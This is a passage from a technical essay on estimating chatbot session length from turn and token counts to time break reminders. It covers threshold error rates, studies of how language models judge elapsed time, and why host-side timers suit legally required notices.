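This ranking is based on how each kind of token arises, not on measured durations. Anyone with timestamped conversations can test it for their own users by fitting a rate for each count on half the conversations and comparing the errors on the other half.

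## Setting a threshold and counting its errors

After picking a count, a developer has to decide how high it must get before the system acts. Any threshold will miss some long sessions and flag some short ones. The developer can measure how often each error happens in past sessions with timestamps, then use the threshold where only the text is available.

### Turning a count into a trigger

1. State the event to detect, such as a session span of more than three hours with a 30-minute inactivity cut-off.
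2. Use timestamps to label each session in a sample as long or not.
3. Group the sessions by count and plot the share of long ones in each group.
4. Pick the cut by weighing the harm of a missed long session against the harm of a false flag.
5. Keep that cut fixed and test it on later sessions, and separately on different groups of users.

In the first step, if the system acts during the conversation, the developer should label each session by how long it had lasted when the turn count reached the threshold, rather than by its final length. In a steady four-hour session of 200 turns, the 100th turn comes after about two hours. A test on finished sessions would count a flag at turn 100 as correct because the session eventually exceeded three hours, but a message at that turn saying three hours had passed would be about an hour early.

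The sample also has to be large if long sessions are rare. If 2 percent of sessions last over three hours, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them. A sample of 5,000 contains about 100, and if the threshold caught 60 of those, the estimated catch rate of 60 percent would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

In the plot, the share of long sessions should rise with the count. If it stays flat, as it might where automated agents produce most of the messages, no threshold will work well.

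*Evidence of Absence* (2026), a study of warnings for drivers about hidden hazards, keeps tuning and testing separate. It uses some of its recordings to find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit, then applies that threshold unchanged to the rest. A limit can sound strict and still allow frequent false alarms. In this study, allowing them in 1 percent of time windows produced 58 per hour of hazard-free driving. That rate is rough, because it comes from six alarms in about six minutes of hazard-free audio, but even that many would be unbearable. A chat developer should set the limit in units that users notice, such as false reminders per person per month.

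A developer can also record when the threshold would trigger a reminder before showing reminders to anyone. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension this way. The extension uses a second model to flag possible problems in chatbot replies, such as invented facts or flattery. In the first week, it recorded its flags without showing them to the 45 participants, and it flagged 43.2 percent of replies. In the second week, when participants could see the flags, it flagged 43.9 percent.

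Many of those flags repeated the same concern over several turns. Grouping the repeats reduced the second week's 1,537 flags to 1,094 separate warnings. A turn threshold needs a similar rule so it doesn't fire again on every later message.

### An example with 100,000 sessions

Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions, of which 2 percent last more than three hours. A threshold of 100 turns flags 60 percent of those long sessions and 3 percent of the others.

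| | Over three hours | Three hours or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 2,940 | 4,140 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 95,060 | 95,860 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Three figures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of long sessions that the threshold flags (1,200 of 2,000, or 60 percent).
- The false positive rate is the share of other sessions that it flags (2,940 of 98,000, or 3 percent).
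- Precision is the share of flags that are correct (1,200 of 4,140, or 29 percent).

So about seven in ten flags are wrong, even though the threshold flags only 3 percent of shorter sessions. Shorter sessions outnumber long ones 49 to 1, so the threshold still flags more of them than long ones.

The threshold classifies 96.3 percent of sessions correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent correctly, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the threshold is useful.

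Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of sessions that are actually long. The next table keeps sensitivity at 60 percent and the false positive rate at 3 percent.

| Share of sessions over three hours | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 2,997 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 300 | 2,985 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,940 | 29% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 51% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 2,700 | 69% |

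The same 100-turn rule could therefore be right most of the time on a companion app and almost never on an office help desk. In practice, the other two rates would probably change too. A service with more three-hour sessions is likely to have more sessions of two and a half hours, which are easy to flag by mistake.

The base rate also matters when a developer adds more long sessions to a sample to measure sensitivity better. If half the sample were long sessions, this threshold would have a precision of 95 percent. The developer has to reweight the sample to match the real proportion of long sessions before reporting precision.

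### Choosing the cut

Raising the threshold removes false flags but misses more long sessions. These invented figures extend the example to other thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct flags | False flags | Missed long sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 turns | 500 | 392 | 1,500 | 56% |
| 150 turns | 800 | 980 | 1,200 | 45% |
| 100 turns | 1,200 | 2,940 | 800 | 29% |
| 50 turns | 1,700 | 11,760 | 300 | 13% |

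Lowering the threshold from 200 turns to 150 catches 300 more long sessions and adds 588 false flags, about two for each additional session caught. Lowering it from 150 to 100 adds about five false flags for each additional session caught, and lowering it from 100 to 50 adds about 18. A developer who considers a missed session ten times as harmful as a false reminder would stop at 100, while one who considers it three times as harmful would stop at 150.

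The 2,940 false flags would be concentrated among fast typists, who would get false reminders repeatedly, while slow typists would account for many of the misses. The test therefore needs separate results for groups such as phone and desktop users, or people who come with a task and people who come to socialise. The developer should also include users whose sessions were not used to choose the threshold. Otherwise, the test may partly measure how well the threshold suits the few people it was based on.

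### What a high count proves

A threshold flag is a guess about duration, but some token counts set a definite minimum. If the model writes at most 100 tokens per second, 50,000 tokens written in sequence must have taken at least 500 seconds, or 8.3 minutes. A safe minimum is based on the fastest speed the service could have reached. At 400 tokens per second, the minimum is about two minutes.

Typing also sets a minimum on how long the conversation lasted. If a user typed 100 messages averaging 12 words, those 1,200 words would take ten minutes at a very fast 120 words per minute. The user can type the next message while the model is still writing, so the two periods may overlap, and the developer should use the larger minimum rather than the sum.

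These minimums are too low to be much use for a three-hour limit. Proving three hours of generation at 100 tokens per second would take 1.08 million tokens, which is more than a million-token context window can hold.

A minimum also doesn't show that the time was continuous or recent. The model could have written those 50,000 tokens during one visit this morning, or in short replies spread over six weeks last spring.

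A low turn count sets no upper limit on a thread's age. Within a single session, the inactivity cut-off limits the gaps between turns, so with a 30-minute cut-off, the first and last of five turns can start at most two hours apart. But only timestamps can confirm that the five turns belong to one session, and the last turn could run for hours.

Even the minimums have exceptions:

- **Imported histories.** A user or a program can load an old transcript into a new conversation. Its hundreds of turns may have taken hours somewhere else, or a model may have invented them all.
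- **Automated users.** A script can send 100 messages in a few seconds, so the typing minimum doesn't apply.
- **Parallel generation.** If ten copies of a model each write 5,000 tokens at the same time, they produce 50,000 tokens in 50 seconds.

The host can often rule these out because it usually knows whether a transcript came from outside and how many copies of the model were running. Someone with only the text usually cannot rule them out.

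### Predicted ranges and combined counts

A threshold of 100 turns puts sessions of 101 and 400 turns in the same category, whereas a predicted range of durations keeps more of the information. Quantile regression can produce this range by fitting curves that a chosen share of sessions falls below. For the 90th percentile, it penalises each minute of underestimate nine times as heavily as each minute of overestimate, so about nine in ten sessions fall below the curve. A second curve, fitted for the 10th percentile, gives the lower end of the range.

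For the example service, the method might give these results:

| Turns | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 min | 35 min | 1 h 12 min |
| 100 | 55 min | 1 h 55 min | 4 h |

Three hours is unlikely at 30 turns but inside the range at 100, so a developer can't tell from a count of 100 whether the conversation has passed three hours. The range shows the developer how uncertain the estimate is, though it doesn't make the count more informative. The same fitted model can be used for both a one-hour and a three-hour limit.

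The developer should check that, within each group of users, about 80 percent of new sessions fall between the two ends. An overall figure of 80 percent could come from 95 percent in one group and 50 percent in another.

Combining counts can help if their errors differ. Suppose a second rule, based on the tokens the model wrote, also catches 60 percent of long sessions and flags 3 percent of the others. If the two rules' errors were independent, requiring both rules to flag a session would give 720 correct flags and 88 false ones, a precision of 89 percent. Accepting a flag from either rule would give 1,680 correct flags and about 5,800 false ones, a precision of 22 percent.

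Real counts are far from independent, because a session with many turns usually has many output tokens too. So the actual gain would be much smaller. A fair test adjusts the combined rule and the plain turn count to produce the same number of false flags, such as 2,940, and compares how many long sessions each catches.

A more complicated rule can also introduce a new kind of error. A turn count only goes up, so it crosses the threshold once. An estimate recalculated after every message may go up and down, and each recalculation is another chance for a false alarm. Phang and colleagues describe this problem in their classifiers for emotional content, which marked a whole conversation if any one message triggered them. If each message had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering such a classifier by mistake, the classifier would wrongly mark 63 percent of 100-message conversations.

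They also tried an adjusted score, the chance that a random sample of a conversation's messages contains a flagged one. With samples of 20, a single flagged message among 200 gives a score of 0.1 instead of 1. The heaviest users scored relatively lower after this adjustment, as expected if some of their flags resulted only from having long conversations. A developer who uses a recalculated estimate should count false alarms per session, not per message.

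### When a threshold goes stale

A threshold depends on the relationship the developer measured between turns and time. Changes to the service can later alter that relationship while the threshold stays the same.

Reply speed is one example. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and found that slower first answers led to fewer follow-up questions. Visitors to that site know they are testing models, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use. If the direction is the same, a faster model would produce more turns and shorten the wait within each one, so more short sessions would reach 100 turns.

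| Change | Likely effect | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster replies | More turns per hour, so more false flags | Reply time and minutes per turn |
| Warmer persona, as in the Agnes AI experiment | More turns per session | Turns per session, compared with duration |
| Compaction or trimming | A count taken from the visible text falls, so more misses | Difference between the visible count and the host's running total |
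| New way of splitting text into tokens | A token threshold fires at a different point | Tokens per word |
| More users who come for company | Quicker turns, so more false flags | Precision for each group of users |

The share of sessions that the threshold flags is the easiest figure to monitor because it needs no timestamps. In the example, that share is 4.1 percent. If it rises to 6.1 percent after an update, the false positive rate may have gone up from 3 to 5 percent, which would lower precision to 20 percent. Or users may be staying longer, with 5.4 percent of sessions now over three hours, which would raise precision to 54 percent. The developer needs a fresh timestamped sample to tell whether precision has fallen or risen.

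The reminders can distort later tests. If a user sees one after two hours and leaves, the log shows a two-hour session and the flag counts as false, although the user might otherwise have stayed for four hours. Where the law allows it, the developer can avoid this by withholding reminders from a small random group of users and measuring errors on that group.

### What false reminders do to users

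Claude has already told people to rest without knowing the time. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports complaints from Reddit users who got this message, including one who often got it at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users found the reminders thoughtful and others annoying. An Anthropic employee called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. One outside expert suggested that a nearly full context window might lead Claude to end the conversation. That would make conversation length the trigger, but nobody has confirmed it.

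Poor timing also annoyed users of *FocusBuddy* (2026), a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts people to take care of themselves at their desks. Eight of the 20 participants complained about prompts that arrived while they were concentrating, for example during a presentation. They didn't object to the prompts themselves. The most common request was for ways to protect their focus, such as a snooze button, and two participants wanted a grace period after finishing a break.

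False reminders may also make people ignore correct ones. *AWARE* (2025), a paper on emergency warning systems, cites research linking false severe-weather alarms to people doing less to protect themselves and trusting later warnings less. A chat pop-up is much less serious than a tornado warning, so users may dismiss it even more quickly.

On the other hand, a discreet notice may do little harm. In Elangovan and colleagues' study, the extension flagged over 40 percent of replies, yet most participants found the flags minimally disruptive. The flags were small labels under the reply that users could ignore, and the researchers paid participants for feedback on them, which may have made people more patient. Nearly all participants said they were more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour noticeably.

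The number of false reminders a developer should accept depends on how much good the correct ones do, and the evidence from other products is not very encouraging. When TikTok tested a prompt for teenagers after 60 minutes of use, their average daily time fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

Gambling researchers have tested break prompts more than anyone else. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review of 55 studies, found mixed and inconclusive evidence for both pop-up messages and forced breaks. In one laboratory study of 141 students, cravings rose after a forced break and were higher after an eight-minute break than after a three-minute one.

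A real-world study of 7,190 Norwegian players found that a forced 90-second break after an hour had no significant effect on the next session, and that players spent more over the following 24 hours. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* criticizes that study's comparison group, because its members had all played for slightly less than an hour and may have been different from the start.

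Longer breaks look more promising. The review describes an online operator that imposed a 60-minute break on anyone who made ten deposits within 24 hours, also a count-based trigger. The share of players who stopped gambling because of a break rose from 0.1 percent to 45 percent on the day. But an hour's lockout is a heavy penalty for a false flag. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six ways of making a chatbot harder to use, and all six increased the workload and task time of the 24 participants. The researchers had already rejected long delays before a reply, partly because these risked feeling punitive. A threshold with 29 percent precision might be good enough for a small notice but is much too unreliable for a lockout.

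The content of the message also matters. An opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues, without an experiment, that telling isolated people their companion is not human could worsen their distress. If it is right, a host that uses a turn count to trigger this message would show it to vulnerable people more often than the law requires.

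None of this evidence compares correct and false duration reminders in a chatbot, so a developer has to estimate their effects from similar cases. If a brief reminder helps as little as TikTok's did, missing a long session does little harm, and a high threshold such as 200 turns makes more sense than a low one.

Reminders may work better when users choose the limit. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students set a spending limit before playing a simulated slot machine. About 90 percent of those who saw a pop-up reminder kept to their limit, compared with 43 percent of those who did not. Claude users can schedule a break reminder after an amount of time they choose, and dismiss it when it appears, according to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026). A turn count would be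 a poor way to time these reminders, because users expect them after the amount of time they chose.

### What the message can say

A reminder based on a count can be accurate if it describes only the count.

| Wording | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|
| "This conversation is long." | The count |
| "You have sent 100 messages in this conversation." | An exact count of the user's messages |
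| "Would you like to take a break?" | Nothing, because it makes no claim |
| "You've been chatting a while." | That a fair amount of time has passed |
| "It's late. Get some rest." | The user's local time |
| "You have been here for three hours." | The elapsed time and when the session began |

The fourth wording, from OpenAI's break reminder, is vague enough to survive a small error but not a large one.

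Messages that don't state a time can be as effective as those that do. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" had more effect on slot-machine players than plain information did. However, in one experiment in the gambling review, players bet more per spin after messages that prompted them to reflect on their play.

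The review also describes a pop-up that appeared when someone had played 1,000 consecutive games within an hour. Players who saw a version stating that very few others exceed that number in one session had shorter sessions than players who saw a more general message. A chatbot could display a similar notice about the number of messages, if the operator had checked the comparison against its own logs.

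Norway's state gambling operator could tell players that they had been playing for 60 minutes, as *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes, because it had timed their sessions. A chatbot with only a 100-turn threshold has no measured time to support such a statement. In the example of 100,000 sessions, the message "You have been here for three hours" would be false in at least 2,940 of the 4,140 sessions where it appeared.

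## Giving the system the time directly

A fixed threshold uses only the length of a conversation. A model can also read the content, which might show that the user mentioned breakfast a while ago and is now talking about dinner. A host with a clock could also give the model the time, or keep track of it without involving the model.

### Judging duration from text

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang and colleagues gave six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply in each pair took longer to generate. Both replies answered the same user message, but one was much longer. They told the models that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed, so the longer reply was the right answer.

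Given only the text, the models were right 66.8 to 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A short program that compared the lengths would have scored close to 100 percent. The models did worse partly because they didn't always go by length. Depending on the model, 26 to 44 percent of their explanations relied instead on content, such as how complex a reply seemed.

In other versions, the researchers added token counts, timestamps or both. In the hardest version, the token counts were accurate, but the timestamps showed that the longer reply took less time. The correct answer was the one that matched the timestamps.

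| Model | Text only | With token counts | With correct timestamps | Timestamps contradict length, token counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8% | 92.7% | 80.9% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 76.8% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 99.9% | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B (reasoning) | 87.9% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 94.3% |
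| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 91.5% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The two small models mostly chose the reply with more tokens, even though the timestamps showed it had finished sooner. The token counts made this error more common. With misleading timestamps alone, Llama 3.1 8B still got 47.7 percent right. Developers who use small models should therefore be wary of giving them a token count and a time together.

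The task tested generation time but left out the user's time. Generation takes up only about 2 percent of a typical gap between turns, so a model could get every pair right and still be unable to distinguish a user who had been there for ten minutes from one who had been there for two hours. The task also required only identifying which reply took longer, not estimating how long either one took.

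### Estimating minutes

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models for a numerical estimate of how long they would need for each of 68 tasks before starting it. The tasks included writing code, summarising and answering questions, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had closer medians, at 0.55 and 0.78 times. However, their estimates had no significant correlation with the true durations.

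GPT-5 also did badly at picking the slower of two tasks when the harder-looking one was faster, getting only 2 of 11 pairs right. The sample is small, but it suggests the model was judging difficulty rather than duration. Estimates made after finishing a task weren't much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and in longer jobs with tools it reported "30 seconds" for work that had taken ten minutes.

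Newer models are better at this, but mainly when the text contains clock readings. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects. Their time forecasts were still usually too high and typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, though they grew roughly in proportion to task length.

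For 23 finished runs, the researchers then asked each agent how long the run had taken. Estimates were almost exact when the agent had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They were also good when the agent had only the transcript, with Sol's typically within about 7 percent. But these transcripts were full of time information, such as file dates and the durations of test runs. After the researchers removed this information, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' by about 2.6. Short exam questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without them, the three agents' estimates were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

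An ordinary chat contains few of these time cues, so the results with the cues removed are more relevant to a break reminder.

An earlier round of tests, with 200 runs in each of two coding tools, compared the agents' estimates with a simple count of visible events in the transcript. In Claude Code, the count correlated at 0.91 with the true runtime, and the agent's own estimate at 0.86. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that these results don't settle whether the agents' estimates add anything to the count. Still, anyone who wants to replace a count with a model's judgement should check that the model does better.

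Like the older models, the newer ones clearly still expect to take longer than they do and still can't reliably tell how long they took without clock readings in the text. Their errors are smaller than those Garikaparthi found for GPT-5, but the tasks were different and mostly longer, so it is hard to say how much of the change is improvement. *AgentTime* did not repeat the test with misleadingly difficult tasks.

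The researchers did not ask a model how long a person had been chatting in any of these experiments. A model could certainly do better than a turn threshold if the user writes that they have been up all night. Otherwise, it has little evidence except the length of the text.

### Whether models use the time they get

Giving a model the time removes the need to guess, but the model may not act on it. Cheng and colleagues tested this with invented conversations in 76 scenarios, such as checking share prices or airline baggage rules. Each conversation ended with a question that the model could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool for a fresh one. At least five people judged whether a fresh check was preferable for a small, a medium and a large gap before the last message. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear answer.

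They scored 18 models by averaging two success rates, one for cases where people wanted a fresh check and one for cases where they didn't. A model that always checked or never checked would therefore score 50 percent. The best model scored just over 55 percent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 percent with a timestamp on every message.

When the host also stated how much time had passed, so that the models didn't have to subtract timestamps, most models did no better, and a few gained between 1 and 4 percentage points. The models often seemed not to use the times at all. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning traces.

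The models called tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. Longer conversations might also have had longer gaps, so the researchers grouped cases with similar gaps, averaging about three minutes in one group and three days in the other. In both groups, the models still called tools more often as the number of turns rose. The researchers suggest that models treat the number of turns as a sign of how old information is. If so, a model with exact times in its context may still rely on turn count, the same poor proxy used in a fixed threshold.

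A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini. Further training on such cases greatly improved all the smaller open models that received it.

More recent models still have this problem. *Before You Continue* (2026) covers 13 models, most released in 2026, and everyday rules that depend on time. In one example, a patient due for a tooth extraction at 11:30 must stop drinking clear fluids two hours beforehand. At 10:05, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cut-off had passed 35 minutes earlier.

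When asked directly, the models calculated elapsed or remaining time correctly in 92.4 percent of cases, but they caught only 30.5 percent of the violations. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9 percent, and no other model reached 50. In matched cases, models caught 36.1 percent of violations when every message had a timestamp, and 18.6 percent when they had only the current time and had to find the time of the earlier event in the conversation.

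Adding a line with the elapsed time raised the rate from 33.6 to 41.6 percent in a larger set of matched cases. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, the line fixed 46 percent of the misses.

Su and colleagues had more encouraging results in their appointment experiment. When their models had to call a clock for the date, 42 of 92 answers still treated a past appointment as upcoming after the call. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced this error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched answers. Adding a note that also stated whether the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 of 123 answers to none.

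The appointment note probably worked better than the elapsed-time line in the dental example because it left less for the model to do. A model told that 35 minutes have passed since the cut-off still has to connect this to a question about sips, while the note gave the result of the comparison. Even with the note, the wording of about half of the answers suggested that the appointment had gone ahead, which nobody had told the model.

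For a break reminder, the host should therefore tell the model that a reminder is due, as well as how much time has passed. If the host gives only the time, such as "Three hours and five minutes have passed," the model still has to recall the limit and compare the two.

### Four ways to supply the time

A host can put a timestamp on every message, add a line stating the elapsed time, let the model call a clock, or run a timer outside the model.

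| Option | Who does the arithmetic | Tokens and caching | Privacy | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on every message | The model | A few tokens per message, and earlier text stays the same | Puts times of day into the transcript | The model ignores the times or miscalculates |
| Line stating elapsed time | The host | One short line per turn, but a changing line near the top prevents reuse of stored results | Need not reveal the time of day | The model doesn't act on it |
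| Clock tool | The model, unless the tool returns elapsed time | A tool description, plus a call and result each time | The model gets the time only when it asks | The model doesn't call it, or calls it and ignores the result |
| Timer outside the model | The host | None | The host keeps a few times, and the model needs none | The host's rule for ending a session is wrong |

**Timestamps.** Cheng and colleagues put the time at the start of each message. In the version that also stated the elapsed time, the opening looked like this:

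`[2025-12-04T10:22:44Z; 2 minutes passed]`

The second part saves the model from finding the previous timestamp and subtracting it. That is useful for deciding whether a share price is out of date, but it doesn't give the length of the session. After 41 turns, the model would still have to add up 40 gaps or find the message that started the session. A host concerned with breaks could use an invented format like this one instead:

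`[2026-12-05T01:52:40-05:00; session: 3 h 5 min; last notice: 3 h 5 min ago; notice due]`

Suppose the session began at 22:47:10 the evening before. With plain timestamps, the model would have to check every gap against the inactivity cut-off to find that starting point. It would then have to add the 1 hour 12 minutes 50 seconds before midnight to the 1 hour 52 minutes 40 seconds after it, and compare the total, 3 hours 5 minutes 30 seconds, with three hours. If compaction had removed the first message, it could not do this. The "-05:00" also shows that the time is local. The "Z" in the first format stands for universal time, in which this message would arrive at 06:52, so the timestamp would not show that it is the middle of the night for the user.

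Passing message times to the model adds tokens, because the model can only read times that are in its context. *Expose Existing Message Timestamps to the Model and User*, a user's request to OpenAI, argues that it would require no more tokens. If a timestamp takes about 20 tokens, putting one on each user message adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation of 100 turns. With turns of 250 tokens each, that is an 8 percent increase.

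Most of that cost disappears if the service reuses stored results from earlier requests, which it can do only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one. Timestamps on old messages don't prevent reuse because they never change, but a line with the current elapsed time changes every turn. If the host puts that line in the system prompt, as in *Before You Continue*, the service must process the whole history again each time. The host can avoid this by putting the line at the start of the newest message and leaving the old lines in place. In that study, models also used the time better when it came with the message they were answering.

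Timestamps give little new information to the company that runs the model, which can already log when each request arrives. They matter more when other people can read the transcript, for example after a user shares a conversation or a researcher publishes a collection, because those readers can see when the user was awake.

Text in a prompt can also mislead. According to *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), the system may leave the timestamp out, a long context may bury it, or the user may contradict it. A user could type a false timestamp in the same format, so the host should remove anything that looks like a timestamp from the user's text before adding its own.

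The researchers tried to avoid these problems by feeding the elapsed seconds directly into a small model's internal calculations instead of the text. After training, the model chose the right action in 93.1 percent of test cases, while the same model trained with timestamps in the prompt reached 98.9 percent. When the researchers shuffled the times fed to the model between cases, accuracy fell to 33.2 percent because the model followed the wrong times, so this method helps only if the clock is right.

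A clock tool helps only if the model recognises that the time matters and calls it. In Su and colleagues' basic version, four reasoning models called the clock in 93.5 percent of cases, but a fifth model called it once in 42 cases. Each call also delays the reply, because the model has to wait for the result before continuing.

To measure a session with an ordinary clock, the model also needs to know when the session started, because the clock gives only the current time. *AgentTime* asked agents to work for a set period and gave them access to a clock. Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. Fable tended to start counting when it first checked the clock. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time and answered after 15 minutes. A tool that returns the time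 since the session began would avoid that mistake if the model calls it.

A tool call or a line in the prompt also has no effect while the user is silent, because the model isn't running. *TIME* (2026) describes a workaround in which the host sends the model messages containing only a timestamp, to show that time is passing. If the model has to process each message as it arrives, a host that sends one every five minutes makes 36 extra requests in three hours, even though it already has the time.

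**Timers outside the model** run in the host's own code, which measures the time and displays the reminder. The model isn't involved, so it can't overlook the time or miscalculate it. Siavoshian and colleagues, whose own method gives the time to a model, recommend ordinary code for simple checks such as deadlines because it is more transparent and reliable. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko kept their timer outside the agent's working environment, so the agent couldn't see or change the recorded runtime.

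### Why a legal interval needs a timer

To comply with a law that requires a notice every three hours, a host only has to check whether three hours have passed since the last notice. To repeat the notice after every pause as well as every three hours, as suggested earlier, the host needs to store only two times per user, when it last gave the notice and when the user was last active.

The app should display the three-hour notice when it is due, without waiting for the user's next message. If messages arrive 2 hours 50 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes after the last notice, a check that runs only on new messages will show the next notice ten minutes late. A host that can act only when a message arrives could show it early, for example with the first message after two and a half hours, because the laws set only a minimum frequency.

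Notices have fixed wording, which is another reason for the host's code to display them instead of the model. A model might rephrase a notice, or leave it out because the user is in the middle of a story. The host's code displays the same words every time and can record when it did so, which gives the operator evidence if someone complains. An operator that missed 15 percent of its notices would regularly break the law, even though catching 85 percent of timing violations is an impressive benchmark result for a model.

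The two stored times should be tied to the user's account rather than to a thread or device, so that opening a new chat on a phone doesn't reset the clock. The server should save the time of the last notice rather than keep a countdown in memory, which a server restart would erase. A daily limit like the one in Adam's Law also requires storing the minutes used so far that day.

This takes less personal data than it might seem. A developer who counts turns to avoid recording when people are awake could instead keep the times only until the session ends. The host never has to pass them to the model or store them in the transcript.

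A timer can't determine what an idle user is doing or how long a pause must be to end an interaction, but a turn count has the same problems and adds its own errors. If the host has a clock and can display a message, there is no good reason to estimate a three-hour interval from turns.

### When counts are all there is

Some people who need an estimate can't get the actual times. The most obvious case is researchers using an old collection of conversations without timestamps, such as ShareGPT. The best they can do is apply a rate measured on similar conversations that have timestamps.

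Someone who writes standing instructions for a chatbot in another company's app can have the same problem if they can't run code or see message times. If they can run code, even in a browser extension, they can start a timer when they first see the conversation and use the counts only to estimate the time before that. Knowing that there were 60 earlier turns and that 40 minutes have passed since then gives a much better estimate than knowing only that there have been 100 turns.

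The third case is a model whose host program doesn't supply the time. A company that releases a model for anyone to download can't make other people's programs do this. If it wants the model to suggest breaks, it has to train the model to do so from the text alone.

The model can still look for clues in what the user writes. In *Before You Continue*, replacing timestamps with phrases such as "Slept the night through, had breakfast" reduced the share of violations caught only slightly, from 46.9 to 41.4 percent, although this comparison used just 39 matched cases. The model can also ask the user for the time. When the answer depended on a time that the conversation didn't contain, the models in that study asked about it in only 3.7 percent of replies, and even Claude Opus 5 asked in 16.7 percent. Developers could probably raise these rates by training or instructing models to ask, and one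 question to the user would replace a very rough estimate.

If the model must act on a count, a rule written in turns is better than one written in minutes. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had models negotiate under limits set either in turns or in real time. The models performed almost perfectly with turn limits but much less reliably with time limits. Telling them how much time remained often helped, while instructing them to track time themselves helped some models and made others worse. An instruction to suggest a break after 30 user messages is therefore more likely to work than one to suggest it after half an hour, as long as the model can still see all 30 messages.
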